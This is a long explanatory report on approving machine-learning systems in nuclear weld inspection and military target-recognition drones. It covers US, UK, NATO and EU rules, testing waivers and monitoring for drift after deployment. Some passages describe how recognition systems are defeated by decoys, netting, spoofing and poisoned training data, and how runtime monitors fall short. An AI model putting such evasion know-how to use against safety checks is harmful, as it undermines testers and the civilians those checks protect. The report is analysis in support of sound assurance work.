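The participants saw no way at present to quantify the reliability of an AI component. They recommended assuming that it will fail, with a probability of 1, where failure could have significant consequences. They also recommended introducing AI in phases, starting where it has no safety significance, and freezing the algorithm so that staff can control every change. For the glove box, the most important change was to build a containment strong enough to withstand any force that a faulty arm could exert, so that engineers would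 not have to prove that the AI would never make the arm strike the wall.

A probability of 1 is a harsh assumption for a weld reader that has passed a blind test, but it is a good way to choose between the second-reader and reader-first arrangements, because only the second-reader arrangement remains acceptable under it.

ONR ran the second sandbox from September 2025 to March 2026 with the Environment Agency, other regulators and four operators. It covered two applications of supervised computer vision, each with a frozen model. The participants held short online sessions to define each application, then spent a day in person on the claims that were hardest to support.

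In the first application, one model would sort weld radiographs into "cleared" and "with defects", and another would decide which defects needed action. A radiographer would review the actionable defects but only a sample of the cleared radiographs. The target was the industry's usual 90% detection with 95% confidence, and the estimated benefit was about £20 million for a typical new power station. This arrangement is close to the reader-first one and has the same weakness. The developers had also trained and tested their models without any images of normal welds, so the tests gave little indication of how often the system would flag a sound weld.

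The second application concerned radioactive waste. One version would estimate how runny a sludge is from video of falling drops, and a person would then decide how far to fill the storage container. Another would pick out particular items for sorting. The current manual process puts no items in the wrong category, but the model detected only about 80% of its targets. A gamma detector would check the items the model identified, but as with unmarked radiographs, this would not find the items the model missed.

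Three of ONR's findings affect the weld reader directly:

- **Defect data are scarce.** Good manufacturing leaves few bad welds to learn from. Developers should decide at the outset whether data from other applications, or synthetic data, are suitable.
- **Suppliers may hold back evidence.** A supplier may regard its training data or model as intellectual property. The operator still needs enough evidence and expertise to judge the product, so it should settle access in the contract before buying.
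- **Approval does not transfer with the model.** The operator must reassess and revalidate a model for each new use, although experience from the first can speed up the work. The 2023 group had gone further, advising operators to assume that existing training data are inadequate for a new use until someone shows otherwise.

The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency organised the third trial, the International RegLab Project. Its first cycle dealt with AI that monitors real-time plant data for anomalies. According to Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026), participants developed a mock case and examined it over two workshops. They also considered using such a system to justify running a plant closer to its operating limits, which is much riskier than using it to raise an additional alarm.

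For high-stakes decisions, they wanted independent barriers and suggested checking the AI's output against fixed rules or a physics model. They concluded that being able to explain an output is not enough when safety depends on it. OECD NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations* adds that such systems need well-governed, representative data, and recommends working groups to develop guidance on verification and other gaps.

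None of these mock cases is an approval. ONR states that the findings of its second sandbox are not a formal regulatory position, and that an independent team will decide on any real application. Its finding of no fundamental conflict with existing regulation was also based on early designs. The developers of the sludge system, for example, had not yet created its training data.

### How the regulators differ

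ONR argues that Britain's goal-setting approach suits AI better than a rules-based system, in which laws, standards and guidance need time to catch up. But inspectors and operators still need guidance on what counts as good enough. In 2021 ONR received a research report that found its safety principles strong but the supporting guidance in need of interpretation for AI. Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) still lists updating the principles and the guidance as future work.

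The NRC works more from detailed rules and guides. Its October 2024 review found these generally sufficient for AI but left application-specific questions, such as how to justify a weld reader, to future work.

The American rules have also been under revision since that review. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025) reports that a May 2025 executive order told the NRC to revise its regulations and guidance comprehensively within 18 months. That period ended in November 2026. The order covers nuclear regulation in general, including fixed deadlines for licensing decisions. An American operator should therefore check which version of a rule or guide is in force before relying on the 2024 conclusion.

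The NRC has continued its work on AI, which it now calls "super intelligence (SI)". It holds annual public workshops and has funded research on using machine learning to plan inspections. It is also working with France's nuclear safety authority, ASNR, and the German safety organisation GRS on a framework for software that analyses text. In the American part of this work, such software analyses reports of events at plants, and experts still make the judgements.

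That project is about tools for regulators, so it offers no guidance on how a French operator should justify a weld reader. ASNR also supported RegLab, as did authorities from Japan, Spain and Canada. This cooperation may eventually produce common expectations, but the operator still has to convince ASNR under French law.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body, offers guidance but does not license plants. Its *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry* is a broad introduction to current uses, data, explanations and the management of an AI system over its life. ONR reported in April 2026 that the IAEA was preparing another document, on safety and security. The existing guidance can help an operator plan a project, but it is too general to serve as a standard of proof for the weld reader.

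### What plants use today

The best-known American deployment is at the Diablo Canyon plant in California. Its owner, Pacific Gas and Electric, announced in 2024 that staff would use a generative AI system to search technical documents. If the system finds the wrong procedure, the error can matter, but the software does not control the reactor and a worker can check the original document.

Drafting paperwork is another early use of AI, outside the plants. In April 2026, Nuclear News reported that the US Department of Energy had completed a proof-of-concept demonstration in which an AI tool generated a chapter of a reactor licence application.

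ONR found "only limited examples" of AI in operational use in the nuclear industry, particularly in support of safety-related functions, and did not name any plant where a learned model performs such a function. Adelard estimates that AI components will first be accepted in Britain for low-integrity uses in one to five years, and for more critical uses, such as control-room systems, in three to ten years. It considers the industry to be early in the research phase that precedes acceptance. An operator proposing the weld reader is therefore unlikely to find a close precedent.

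### Can the design make up for an unproven model?

ONR published Adelard's two research reports in April 2026. In its summary, ONR says that research has so far been "unable to identify suitable ways to assure safety and security" where AI failures have significant consequences, and that AI could succeed in a wide range of nuclear uses in combination with other technologies. ONR adds its own observation that there are now signs that a suitable architecture may make some systems containing AI demonstrably safe enough.

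The two statements are consistent because the first is about the AI and the second is about the system around it. Adelard argues that an AI component cannot currently be as reliable as conventional software, except perhaps in the simplest applications. The rest of the system must therefore tolerate the component's failures, or detect them early enough to recover.

This is a strong objection to using AI for a job that conventional software already does well, such as shutting down a reactor. It is weaker for the weld reader, because conventional software has no established record of reading radiographs as well as people do. The relevant comparison there is with a human inspector who misses about one crack in ten.

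Adelard's scheme for rating risk makes the same distinction between roles. The rating depends on how much a failure would affect safety functions and whether anyone would notice it. A crack missed by a reader that works alone could have a significant effect and remain unnoticed for years, so it gets the highest rating. If the reader can only add to an inspector's findings, the effect of a failure is much smaller and so is the rating.

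The evidence for the progress ONR reports is still thin, because its summary does not identify a completed safety case that supports it. The strengthened glove box is a convincing design in principle, but it was only a workshop proposal. Such designs can also remove much of the benefit of using AI. Running the weld reader after a person has read the radiographs should find more cracks, but it saves no inspection time, so the operator would probably lose much of the £20 million that ONR's partners hoped for. To save that time, the operator would have to justify letting the software clear radiographs that nobody reads. Neither the sandboxes nor the research reports have produced an accepted way to justify this where a missed crack could cause a serious accident.

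## Get a military system accepted

A nuclear operator that cannot justify using an AI reader can keep paying inspectors, but a defence ministry may have no safe way to wait. If it delays the target-recognising drone for another year of tests, some soldiers will die because they still have to look for enemy tanks from within the tanks' firing range.

The ministry also writes the requirement, runs the tests and accepts the remaining risk. Its tests have to allow for an opponent who wants the drone to fail. Much of the evidence is secret because publishing the conditions in which the drone mistakes a tank for a lorry would show an enemy how to hide tanks.

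### Find out how the rules classify the drone

The most detailed public rules on autonomous weapons are in the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). The directive requires designers to leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" when commanders and operators use force. It does not ban autonomous weapons. It also does not require a "human in the loop", a phrase that never appears in Pentagon policy, according to *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS.

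How much else the directive demands depends on what the drone does after launch:

| Version of the drone | Category | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Carries no weapon and sends labelled images to an operator | Probably outside the directive | No |
| Attacks only the vehicle that the operator has picked | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Attacks any tank of a given model that it finds in a set area | Autonomous | Yes |
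| Defends a staffed base against incoming drones while an operator supervises | Autonomous, but exempt | No |

The difference between the second and third versions is easy to miss. A weapon is still semi-autonomous if the operator selects a whole group of targets, such as one particular formation of tanks. But if the operator orders an attack on any tank of a certain model, the software chooses the target, because a model is a class rather than a specific group.

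The directive excludes unarmed platforms, so it may not apply at all to a drone that only reports what it sees, even though a wrong label can lead another aircraft to fire and kill people. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the whole kill chain, from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. That would cover such drones, but it would also bring a lot of ordinary software under weapons policy.

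A weapon's category also depends on how it is intended to be used. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, points out that the military fields some weapons as semi-autonomous only because policy requires operators to use them that way, although the weapons could select targets themselves. A developer whose drone has a mode for selecting its own targets should collect evidence for that mode early, since a commander may want to switch it on when the enemy jams the radio link.

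The rest of the process is easiest to follow with the armed drone that searches an area for tanks, because that version has to go through every step.

### Ask the lawyers while the design can still change

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires member states that study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Britain has joined the treaty. The United States has not, but it reviews weapons under its own policy. Directive 3000.09 requires a preliminary legal review before formal development and another before fielding.

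The lawyers ask whether a treaty bans this type of weapon and whether the weapon causes unnecessary suffering. A drone with an ordinary warhead is likely to pass both tests. The lawyers also ask whether its users can direct it at military targets, and to answer that they need evidence from the engineers. A claim that the drone can tell tanks from ambulances is of little use to them without error rates for each kind of vehicle, in the terrain and weather where the army expects to fight. The preliminary review takes place before those figures exist, so the lawyers can use it to tell the team which ones they will need.

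They may also approve the drone with conditions, such as using it only where there is no civilian traffic. Their approval covers the weapon in its expected use, but a commander must still judge each attack under the law of war, including whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive.

Article 36 has serious weaknesses as a safeguard. It sets no review method, leaves each state to review its own weapons, and doesn't require anyone to publish the results. The legal duty is firm, but outsiders can rarely tell how well a state has carried it out.

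### Test it against people who want it to fail

The safety engineers have meanwhile listed the hazards and graded the drone's software at the most demanding level under MIL-STD-882E. Besides a wrong label, their list should include hazards such as the drone leaving its area, coming back with a live warhead, or obeying an enemy who has broken into its radio link.

Developmental tests then show whether the drone meets its specification, usually under controlled conditions with engineers present. In operational tests, ordinary soldiers use it in realistic conditions while an opposing team tries to defeat it. Directive 3000.09 requires both kinds of test for every weapon it covers, however the Pentagon buys it. Jamming, spoofing (feeding the system false signals) and decoys all count as causes of failure, so a supplier can't excuse a bad result by blaming the opposing team's tactics.

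Testers must also confirm that engineers can quickly retrain the drone's algorithms on new data. An army needs this because an enemy who discovers that a certain netting works against the drone will put it on every tank. In aviation, by contrast, retraining is a disturbance that the applicant has to control.

Suppose the operational test gives these invented results:

| Condition | Military vehicles labelled correctly | Civilian vehicles labelled as military |
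|---|---|---|
| Open ground, clear weather | 188 of 200 (94%) | 3 of 300 (1%) |
| Town, clear weather | 68 of 80 (85%) | 8 of 200 (4%) |
| Snow | 33 of 60 (55%) | 6 of 100 (6%) |
| Netting chosen by the opposing team | 21 of 60 (35%) | Not tested |

The overall score for military vehicles is 78%, which does not match the score in any of these conditions. The error rates for civilian vehicles look low, but their effect depends on the proportion of vehicles in the area that are civilian. In a town where 20 of 1,000 vehicles are military, the drone would correctly mark 17 military vehicles and wrongly mark about 39 civilian ones, so about seven in ten marks would be wrong. On open ground at the front, where 90 of 100 vehicles are military, fewer than one mark in 800 would be wrong.

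The sample of 300 is also small, and with three errors the true error rate could be as high as 2.6% at 95% confidence. Showing an error rate below one in a thousand would take 3,000 ambulances, more than any plausible operational test would include. Much of the protection for civilians therefore has to come from limits on use.

Based on these results, the army could limit attacks to open ground with hardly any civilian traffic and prohibit them in snow. The directive already requires a weapon to complete its attack within the time and area that the commander intends, and otherwise to stop or ask the operator. Run-time assurance can enforce the time and area limits because conventional software can measure both. The commander has to find out by other means whether civilians have moved into the area.

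### Get senior approval, or a waiver

Three senior officials must approve the drone before formal development: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They check its design, test plans and legal review. The drone needs approval again before it is fielded, and the under secretary for acquisition then takes the place of the one for research and engineering. In this second review, the officials check the test results, training and operators' controls.

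The directive gives Pentagon officials no specific threshold for acceptable risk. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and adds that this does not mean avoiding all risk by never attacking. Officials can therefore stop reducing the risk once they consider it acceptable for the mission, whereas the ALARP duty would require a British nuclear operator to continue as far as reasonably practicable.

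In cases of urgent military need, any of the officials responsible for these reviews can ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense for a waiver. As the directive is worded, the waiver covers the senior review and its checks. Other parts of the directive still require the weapon to be tested and its legality reviewed, but senior reviewers no longer have to confirm that this was done.

The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic criticises the lack of transparency about waivers, and objects that the directive does not explain what an "appropriate level" of human judgment is. Human Rights Watch (2023) makes the same complaint, and warns that the United States would lose exclusive control over autonomous weapons once it exported them. The vagueness has a defensible purpose, since a missile-defence battery and a drone over a town require different amounts of human judgment. But a supplier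 cannot tell from the text whether the drone's controls are good enough.

### Check which American policy is in force

The 2023 text may soon be replaced. On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon, in National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year after that. CSIS notes that this puts the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* also gave early September as the deadline for the update. No replacement appears to have become public by early December, so a supplier should ask the programme office in writing which version applies to its contract.

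In June 2026, soon after the president's order, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the dangers of rapidly revising the Pentagon's autonomous weapons policy. He asked how the Pentagon would protect American and allied forces if it fielded weapons faster, shortened testing or restricted human judgment over the use of force (Gallego, 2026). DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) also describes the revision as rapid.

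The Pentagon had already made testing a lower priority. In May 2025 Hegseth cut the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation to 46 people, about half its previous staff. Congress created the office in 1983 so that someone other than the buyers would judge whether weapons work. Directive 3000.09 still requires the office to set standards for realistic tests of autonomous weapons and to evaluate such weapons under its oversight.

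Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 went further by listing test and certification requirements among the obstacles to rapid fielding and giving a new board the power to waive requirements that do not come from statute. Because Directive 3000.09 is policy, the board could in principle waive its testing requirements, even though the directive's own waiver clause does not cover them. Hegseth also ordered that AI suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* says this implied that the Pentagon would reassess its earlier restraints.

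Williams (2026) reports in *Under new management* that Hegseth also moved responsibility for unmanned offensive and defensive systems to a new, single portfolio manager. That manager would be an obvious person to ask about the drone's route to approval.

Congress is moving partly in the other direction. According to the Institute for Law & AI, most of the AI provisions in the defence act for 2026 concern faster adoption or governance, and one requires a standard framework for assessing the AI models the Pentagon uses. Drafts of the 2027 act address autonomous weapons policy directly. If Congress puts the review requirements into law, the Deputy Secretary and the new board could waive them only if the law allowed it.

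### Britain, NATO and the European Union

Britain's main document is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. It turns the five ethical principles of the ministry's 2022 AI policy into duties for project teams. The principles are human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. Each part of the ministry must name a senior officer responsible for its use of AI, and teams must keep their risk assessments up to date throughout the system's life. Contractors take on these duties mainly through their contracts.

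The 2022 policy also rules out weapons that select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement", a phrase hardly more precise than the American one. In December 2023 a House of Lords committee urged the government to define autonomous weapons, and the government declined.

JSP 936 applies in addition to the safety rules. For an aircraft, a named duty holder in the armed forces must judge that the risk to life is tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). A supplier therefore needs a safety case much like the one for the weld reader, but it must also cover failures caused by an enemy.

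NATO adopted six principles for AI in 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Governability includes being able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. NATO revised its AI strategy in 2024 and kept the principles. Its Data and AI Review Board began work on a certification standard in 2023. But NATO does not approve its members' weapons, so a drone that Britain has accepted still has to satisfy the Polish or German defence ministry.

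The EU has no binding counterpart, because the AI Act excludes purely military systems. The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) is a white paper that calls itself "food for thought". Its named authors come mostly from industry, including Airbus, Thales and the missile maker MBDA, with some from ministries and universities. The paper adopts the W-shaped process from aviation and recommends a European register of AI risks in defence, shared test facilities, and ways to qualify a system in small increments.

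It also recommends more run-time assurance, which suits defence because an enemy can create conditions that no developer foresaw. Suppliers stand to benefit from this recommendation because it shifts effort away from proving a model's quality before delivery. Run-time assurance doesn't help much with the drone's hardest error, because a monitor can keep the drone inside its area but can't reliably detect when it has mistaken an ambulance for a tank.

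The power to set requirements aside is spread across several people:

| Requirement | Who can waive it or accept the risk | What still applies |
|---|---|---|
| US senior review | Deputy Secretary of Defense, for urgent military need | Testing and legal review |
| US system-safety risk | Programme manager for medium or low risk, a programme executive for serious risk, the service's acquisition chief for high risk | The users' representative must agree to a serious or high risk |
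| Pentagon policies that slow AI projects | Board created under the 2026 strategy | Statutes and international law |
| Some UK safety law | Defence Secretary, by exemption | Standards as good as the law's where reasonably practicable |
| The law of war | Nobody | All of it |

### What audits and tests have found

In a February 2022 report, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted at least 685 AI projects at the Pentagon. Most of the AI meant for combat was still in development. In June 2023 the GAO found that the Pentagon had no department-wide guidance for buying AI, so each service was deciding for itself what to require from suppliers. The assessment framework that Congress has since required should provide some of that guidance.

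Test results for recognition systems seldom become public, and most of the published ones come from officials' remarks and journalists. In February 2024, Bloomberg reported results for Maven, a Pentagon system that finds targets in images and other data. Soldiers of the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven. Maven's figure fell below 30% in snow.

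An experimental Air Force system trained to recognise a missile from an oblique angle performed poorly when testers showed it several missiles from nearly overhead. Major General Daniel Simpson said in December 2021 that it was right perhaps 25% of the time, but its confidence was 90%. An operator who saw only the confidence figure would have trusted the system.

Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) describes a test in which eight US Marines tried to approach a camera system trained to detect people walking. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one disguised himself as a fir tree. The system detected none of them. The Marines defeated it without an optimisation program, which is a good reason to hire an inventive opposing team before paying for a sophisticated attack.

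None of these anecdotes and averages includes the number of trials or the false-alarm rate, and the systems have changed since. But they all show that accuracy falls sharply when conditions differ from the training data. The Maven figures also show that armies will use a recognition system that is less accurate than their soldiers if it searches much faster and people check the results.

### What Ukraine adds

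In Ukraine, developers and soldiers have put drones into combat after far less testing than peacetime rules require, and have used the results to improve them. Watling and Reynolds estimate in *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War* (2025) that 60% to 80% of Ukraine's small attack drones fail to reach their target. Yet drones caused 60% to 70% of the damage to Russian equipment. A civil authority would never certify a system with that failure rate, but these drones became one of the war's most important weapons because they are cheap and a failure usually means losing only the drone.

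Machine-learning software has helped most in the last part of a drone's flight, where jamming cuts the radio link. The pilot picks a target on the screen, and the software keeps the drone pointed at it. Kateryna Bondar, in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), reports that such guidance raises the success rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. At 15%, a unit needs about seven drones for each hit, and at 75% it needs one or two. Bondar also found that AI-enhanced drones were still rare, making up about 10,000 of the nearly two million drones bought in 2024.

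Those figures measure only how often the drone hits a target that a person has already identified, such as a tank. By the American definition, the drone is semi-autonomous. Ukraine's experience therefore strongly supports fielding guidance software quickly, but only weakly supports doing the same with software that decides what to attack. Units film their hits to get credit for them, and nobody collects the mistakes as carefully.

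### Does speed justify less testing?

The Pentagon bases its case for speed on the same war. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, October 2026) quotes a spokesperson who said that the task force responsible for defence against drones would not tolerate "a slow-moving bureaucracy" while the threat was moving fast. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo on the same subject, corrected and reissued in November, is meant to reform approvals that have historically been slow.

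A good argument for faster testing is that results can go out of date. If an enemy changes its camouflage every month, a six-month test will measure a drone partly against camouflage the enemy no longer uses. Soldiers will also have spent half a year without the drone by the time it is approved.

Critics reply that a fast system leaves people too little time to catch its errors. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that they gave this warning at a hearing in Washington in September 2026. Something like this may already have happened in Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972, citing six intelligence officers, reported that a system called Lavender marked people as suspected militants, that the army knew that about 10% of these identifications were wrong, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on each one.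 The Israeli military disputes this account and says that analysts check targets independently.

Older weapons have made such mistakes too. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as an incoming missile, and the operators had very little time to question the classification. Ten days later another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy jet, killing its pilot. Patriot contained no neural network, but it is the kind of supervised defensive weapon that Directive 3000.09 exempts from senior review.

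Soldiers also stop using weapons that prove unreliable. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Ukrainian forces had stopped using the Altius attack drone, made by the American company Anduril, because it crashed and missed its targets. Anduril defends frequent failure in testing as part of fast development. That is a fair description of how good drones are developed, but it is an argument for suppliers to test more, so that they find the faults before soldiers do.

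Much of the disagreement can be resolved by considering whom a failure would harm. If the drone misses a tank, the army loses a cheap drone and perhaps an opportunity, and it can reasonably accept that risk and learn in the field. If the drone attacks an ambulance, it harms people who had no say in the decision. The army may not learn of the error, in which case fielding the drone early will not help correct it. It makes sense to field quickly the functions whose failures the army can see and bear, and to keep the full tests for target selection. Testers can also save time by running each new version on stored images and reserving field trials for new camouflage and new places.

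This leaves open what a country should do when it is losing a war and has no alternative. The Deputy Secretary's waiver exists for such cases, and most people would want something like it. An official who uses it should at least know what the missing tests would have measured and tighten the limits on the system's use accordingly.

### The Geneva decision

International rules specific to autonomous weapons are still only planned. Countries have discussed them for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with 128 member states. The treaty's expert group adopted a report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a UN transcript of its chair's remarks to a preparatory meeting. Burkhalter writes in *Will killer robots be banned after a conference in Geneva?* that the states agreed on a definition of these weapons and some basic principles.

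Before the November conference, *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), from the International Committee of the Red Cross, pressed for a binding treaty. It argued that users of autonomous weapons will probably not know who or what the weapon will strike, or when and where. Limits on time and area, such as those in Directive 3000.09, partly reduce the uncertainty about when and where, but the commander still won't know which vehicle the drone will select.

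Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed starting treaty negotiations. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). But the convention works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the existing law of war already covers autonomous weapons.

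On 21 November the conference agreed that the expert group will draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028. States will decide only after that whether it binds them. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement", while activists complained of a "watered-down mandate".

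The decision doesn't change what the drone's developers must do or may do. The law of war and Article 36 reviews still apply. But an army may keep a drone for ten years or more, and in that time a binding text could restrict the version that chooses its own targets. To guard against that, a buyer can require a design that lets the army remove the autonomous mode and keep the rest in service.

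## Keep the approval valid when things change

The drone's test results apply only to the version tested, under the test conditions. Approval of a learned system therefore covers a particular trained model, the data used to develop it, the hardware it runs on and its operational design domain (ODD). When one of these changes, some of the evidence no longer applies.

| Change | Evidence that stops applying | What to repeat |
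|---|---|---|
| The nuclear plant buys a new film scanner | Blind test of the weld reader on scans from the old one | Scan the test films again and rerun the test |
| The supplier retrains the runway network | Every test of the old network | All model tests, the check of the new data, and tests of the complete landing system |
| The flight computer's processor goes out of production | Tests on the old computer | The same images on the new one, with a check of its speed |
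| The army sends the drone to a desert | Results from farmland | Data check, field tests and legal review for the desert |

Other changes happen without anyone modifying the system. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC distinguish data drift, in which the inputs stop resembling the original data, from model drift, in which the relationship the model learned no longer holds. An ageing scanner that makes radiographs darker causes data drift. A new welding process causes model drift if it produces cracks that look like harmless marks on older welds. Model drift of this kind is harder to notice because the images still look familiar.

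### What to do once the system is in use

1. Freeze the configuration. Engineers record the exact weights, image processing, thresholds, software and hardware, so that staff can check that the approved version is the one running.
2. Log inputs and outputs. The log should include the image itself, because engineers will want to run later versions on it.
3. Sample and label cases. An expert who has not seen the system's output gives the right answer for a random sample.
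4. Look for drift in the labelled cases and in the inputs.
5. Assess which claims in the approval a change affects.
6. Revalidate those claims.
7. Withdraw the system if it crosses a limit. The team should set the limit before service begins, when nobody yet depends on the system.

These steps apply over weeks and years, unlike the monitors, which act within seconds. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026), a study from the University of the Witwatersrand, proposes adding drift detection and oversight of retraining to aviation's existing processes. It finds that practical guidance for systems in service is still vague or leaves the method to developers and operators. They therefore have to decide themselves how many cases to label.

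### How long it takes to notice a change

In the invented field test, the drone labelled 1% of civilian vehicles on open ground as military. Suppose the army wants to know if that rate rises to 2%. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real rise (the test's power). The number of labelled cases it needs is about

n = [1.645√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842√(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

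where p₀ is 0.01, p₁ is 0.02, and the two constants come from the 5% and the 80%. The answer is about 800 civilian vehicles. If an analyst labels one a day, the test takes more than two years.

Among 800 vehicles, the army would expect 8 errors at the old rate and 16 at the new one, and it could raise the alarm at 13. A jump to 10% would show much sooner, because two errors among the first 30 vehicles would be enough. Labelled samples are therefore a good way to detect a breakdown but not a slow decline.

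The number of trials needed to detect a doubling of a small error rate is roughly eight divided by the original rate. The runway camera's limit in clear daylight is 2 × 10⁻⁵ serious errors per approach, so the team would need 400,000 approaches. Three hundred airliners landing four times a day would make that many in 11 months. But if new paint at one airport causes the doubling, and that airport has ten such landings a day, collecting enough approaches there would take 110 years.

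Serious errors are too rare for the team to wait for statistics on them. The team should investigate each one individually and also count smaller errors, which are more frequent. If one approach in twenty contains an error of more than one pixel, about 150 approaches are enough to detect a doubling of that rate. Counting small errors helps only if they have the same causes as large ones.

The weld reader has a related problem, because only one radiograph in 200 shows a crack. To notice that the proportion of missed cracks had doubled from 7% to 14%, the plant would need about 100 cracks, or 20,000 randomly chosen radiographs. The plant can instead test the reader on films with known cracks, as long as staff rescan the films each time, because a frozen model gives the same answer whenever it receives the same stored file. This test can reveal a faulty scanner or a bad update, but not a new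 kind of crack.

A plant can detect some changes without labels. If the reader normally marks 6% of radiographs and starts marking 9%, the plant can detect the change within about 450 radiographs. This is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the reader is faulty, because the welding may have got worse. Frequent testing also produces false alarms. If a plant runs a fresh test every month, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, it has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

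### Revalidate what the change affects

Repeating every test after every change would discourage suppliers from correcting faults. ONR says not every change needs complete revalidation. It recommends a proportionate assessment of whether the change affects the inputs, data quality, the model's behaviour or the safety functions that depend on it.

Replacing the scanner doesn't change the weights of the network that reads the radiographs, so its training records still apply. But retraining a network on snowy runways may also change how it behaves in other conditions. The team can compare the old and new versions with far less labelling by running both on the same logged cases and having experts label only those where they disagree. If they disagree on 20 of 3,000 radiographs, those 20 labels are enough to show which version makes fewer errors. Suppose the old version is right on 15 and the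 new one on 5. If the two were equally good, the new one would be right on 5 or fewer only about 2% of the time. The comparison doesn't reveal errors that both versions make, so the plant still needs a test that measures the absolute error rate.

A new version can also run alongside the old one without influencing anyone's decisions. According to mefby, EASA's latest draft guidance allows such "shadow operations" as a way to gather experience.

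### Agree on changes in advance

A supplier and an authority can also agree on some changes before they happen. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already allows this for medical devices that contain AI. *FDA Guidances on AI-Enabled Devices* (Nichols, 2025) describes the agency's final guidance on "predetermined change control plans", in which the manufacturer states which changes it intends to make, how it will test them and what risks they bring. Once the FDA has authorised the plan with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Similarly, under the EU AI Act, changes that the provider defined at the first conformity assessment do not count as a substantial modification.

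A plan for the weld reader might let the supplier retrain it once a year on new radiographs of the same weld types, without changing the network design. Each new version would have to pass a blind test on cracks the developers had never seen. Adding a weld type would fall outside the plan and need a new justification.

The plan should compare each version with the one originally approved, not just with the previous one. If ten updates each lower the detection rate by half a percentage point, every change looks negligible, but together they reduce the rate from 93% to 88%.

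### Why authorities prefer frozen models

A frozen model gets worse as conditions move away from its training data. A model that learned in service could adapt by itself, but after its first update it would no longer be the model that was tested. The FAA warns that such a model might learn something inaccurate, or something that does not apply elsewhere, and perform worse than before.

If the weld reader learned from the inspectors' decisions, it would learn to treat each crack an inspector missed as a sound weld, and would become less likely to mark similar cracks. It would gradually lose its ability to find the cracks that inspectors miss, which is the reason for having it.

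To get approval for a system that keeps learning in service, its developers would have to show that it learns from correct answers, that an intruder cannot feed it false ones, that no update can push performance below the approved minimum, and that staff can restore an earlier version. If 300 aircraft each learned from different airports, the developers would have to show this for 300 different networks.

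An automatic test before each update lets some bad versions through when it is repeated many times. A reader that finds only 90% of cracks has a 4.7% chance of passing the 29-crack test. Out of 100 such versions, about five would pass by luck, and weekly updates would produce 100 versions in two years. The developers could require a larger, fresh test each time, but then they would be releasing a series of frozen models, which authorities can already assess. If the FAA writes new regulations for true learning in service, the rules could require active monitoring or recurrent certification.

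For the drone, the best compromise is frequent retraining on the ground, because testers can still examine each version before soldiers use it.

### Language models from outside suppliers

General-purpose language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, are difficult to control in this way. The buyer usually cannot see the weights or the training data, so it cannot tell whether the model was trained on the buyer's test questions. The supplier may replace the model within months, or change its filters and built-in instructions without changing its name. A model that will answer almost any question also has no fixed ODD to check the data against.

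A buyer can regain some control by approving one task instead of the whole model. For example, an airline might let mechanics use a model only to find passages in the current maintenance manual. The approved configuration would include the model version, the instructions, the settings and the edition of the manual. Because these models can answer the same question differently each time, testers should ask each question several times. Repeating a fixed set of questions daily would help reveal changes the supplier had not announced.

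When the model finds a passage, the mechanic can check it against the original page. But if the model leaves out a second warning elsewhere in the manual, the mechanic has no reason to look for it. So the airline still has to measure how often the model omits something important.

### What the three sectors allow

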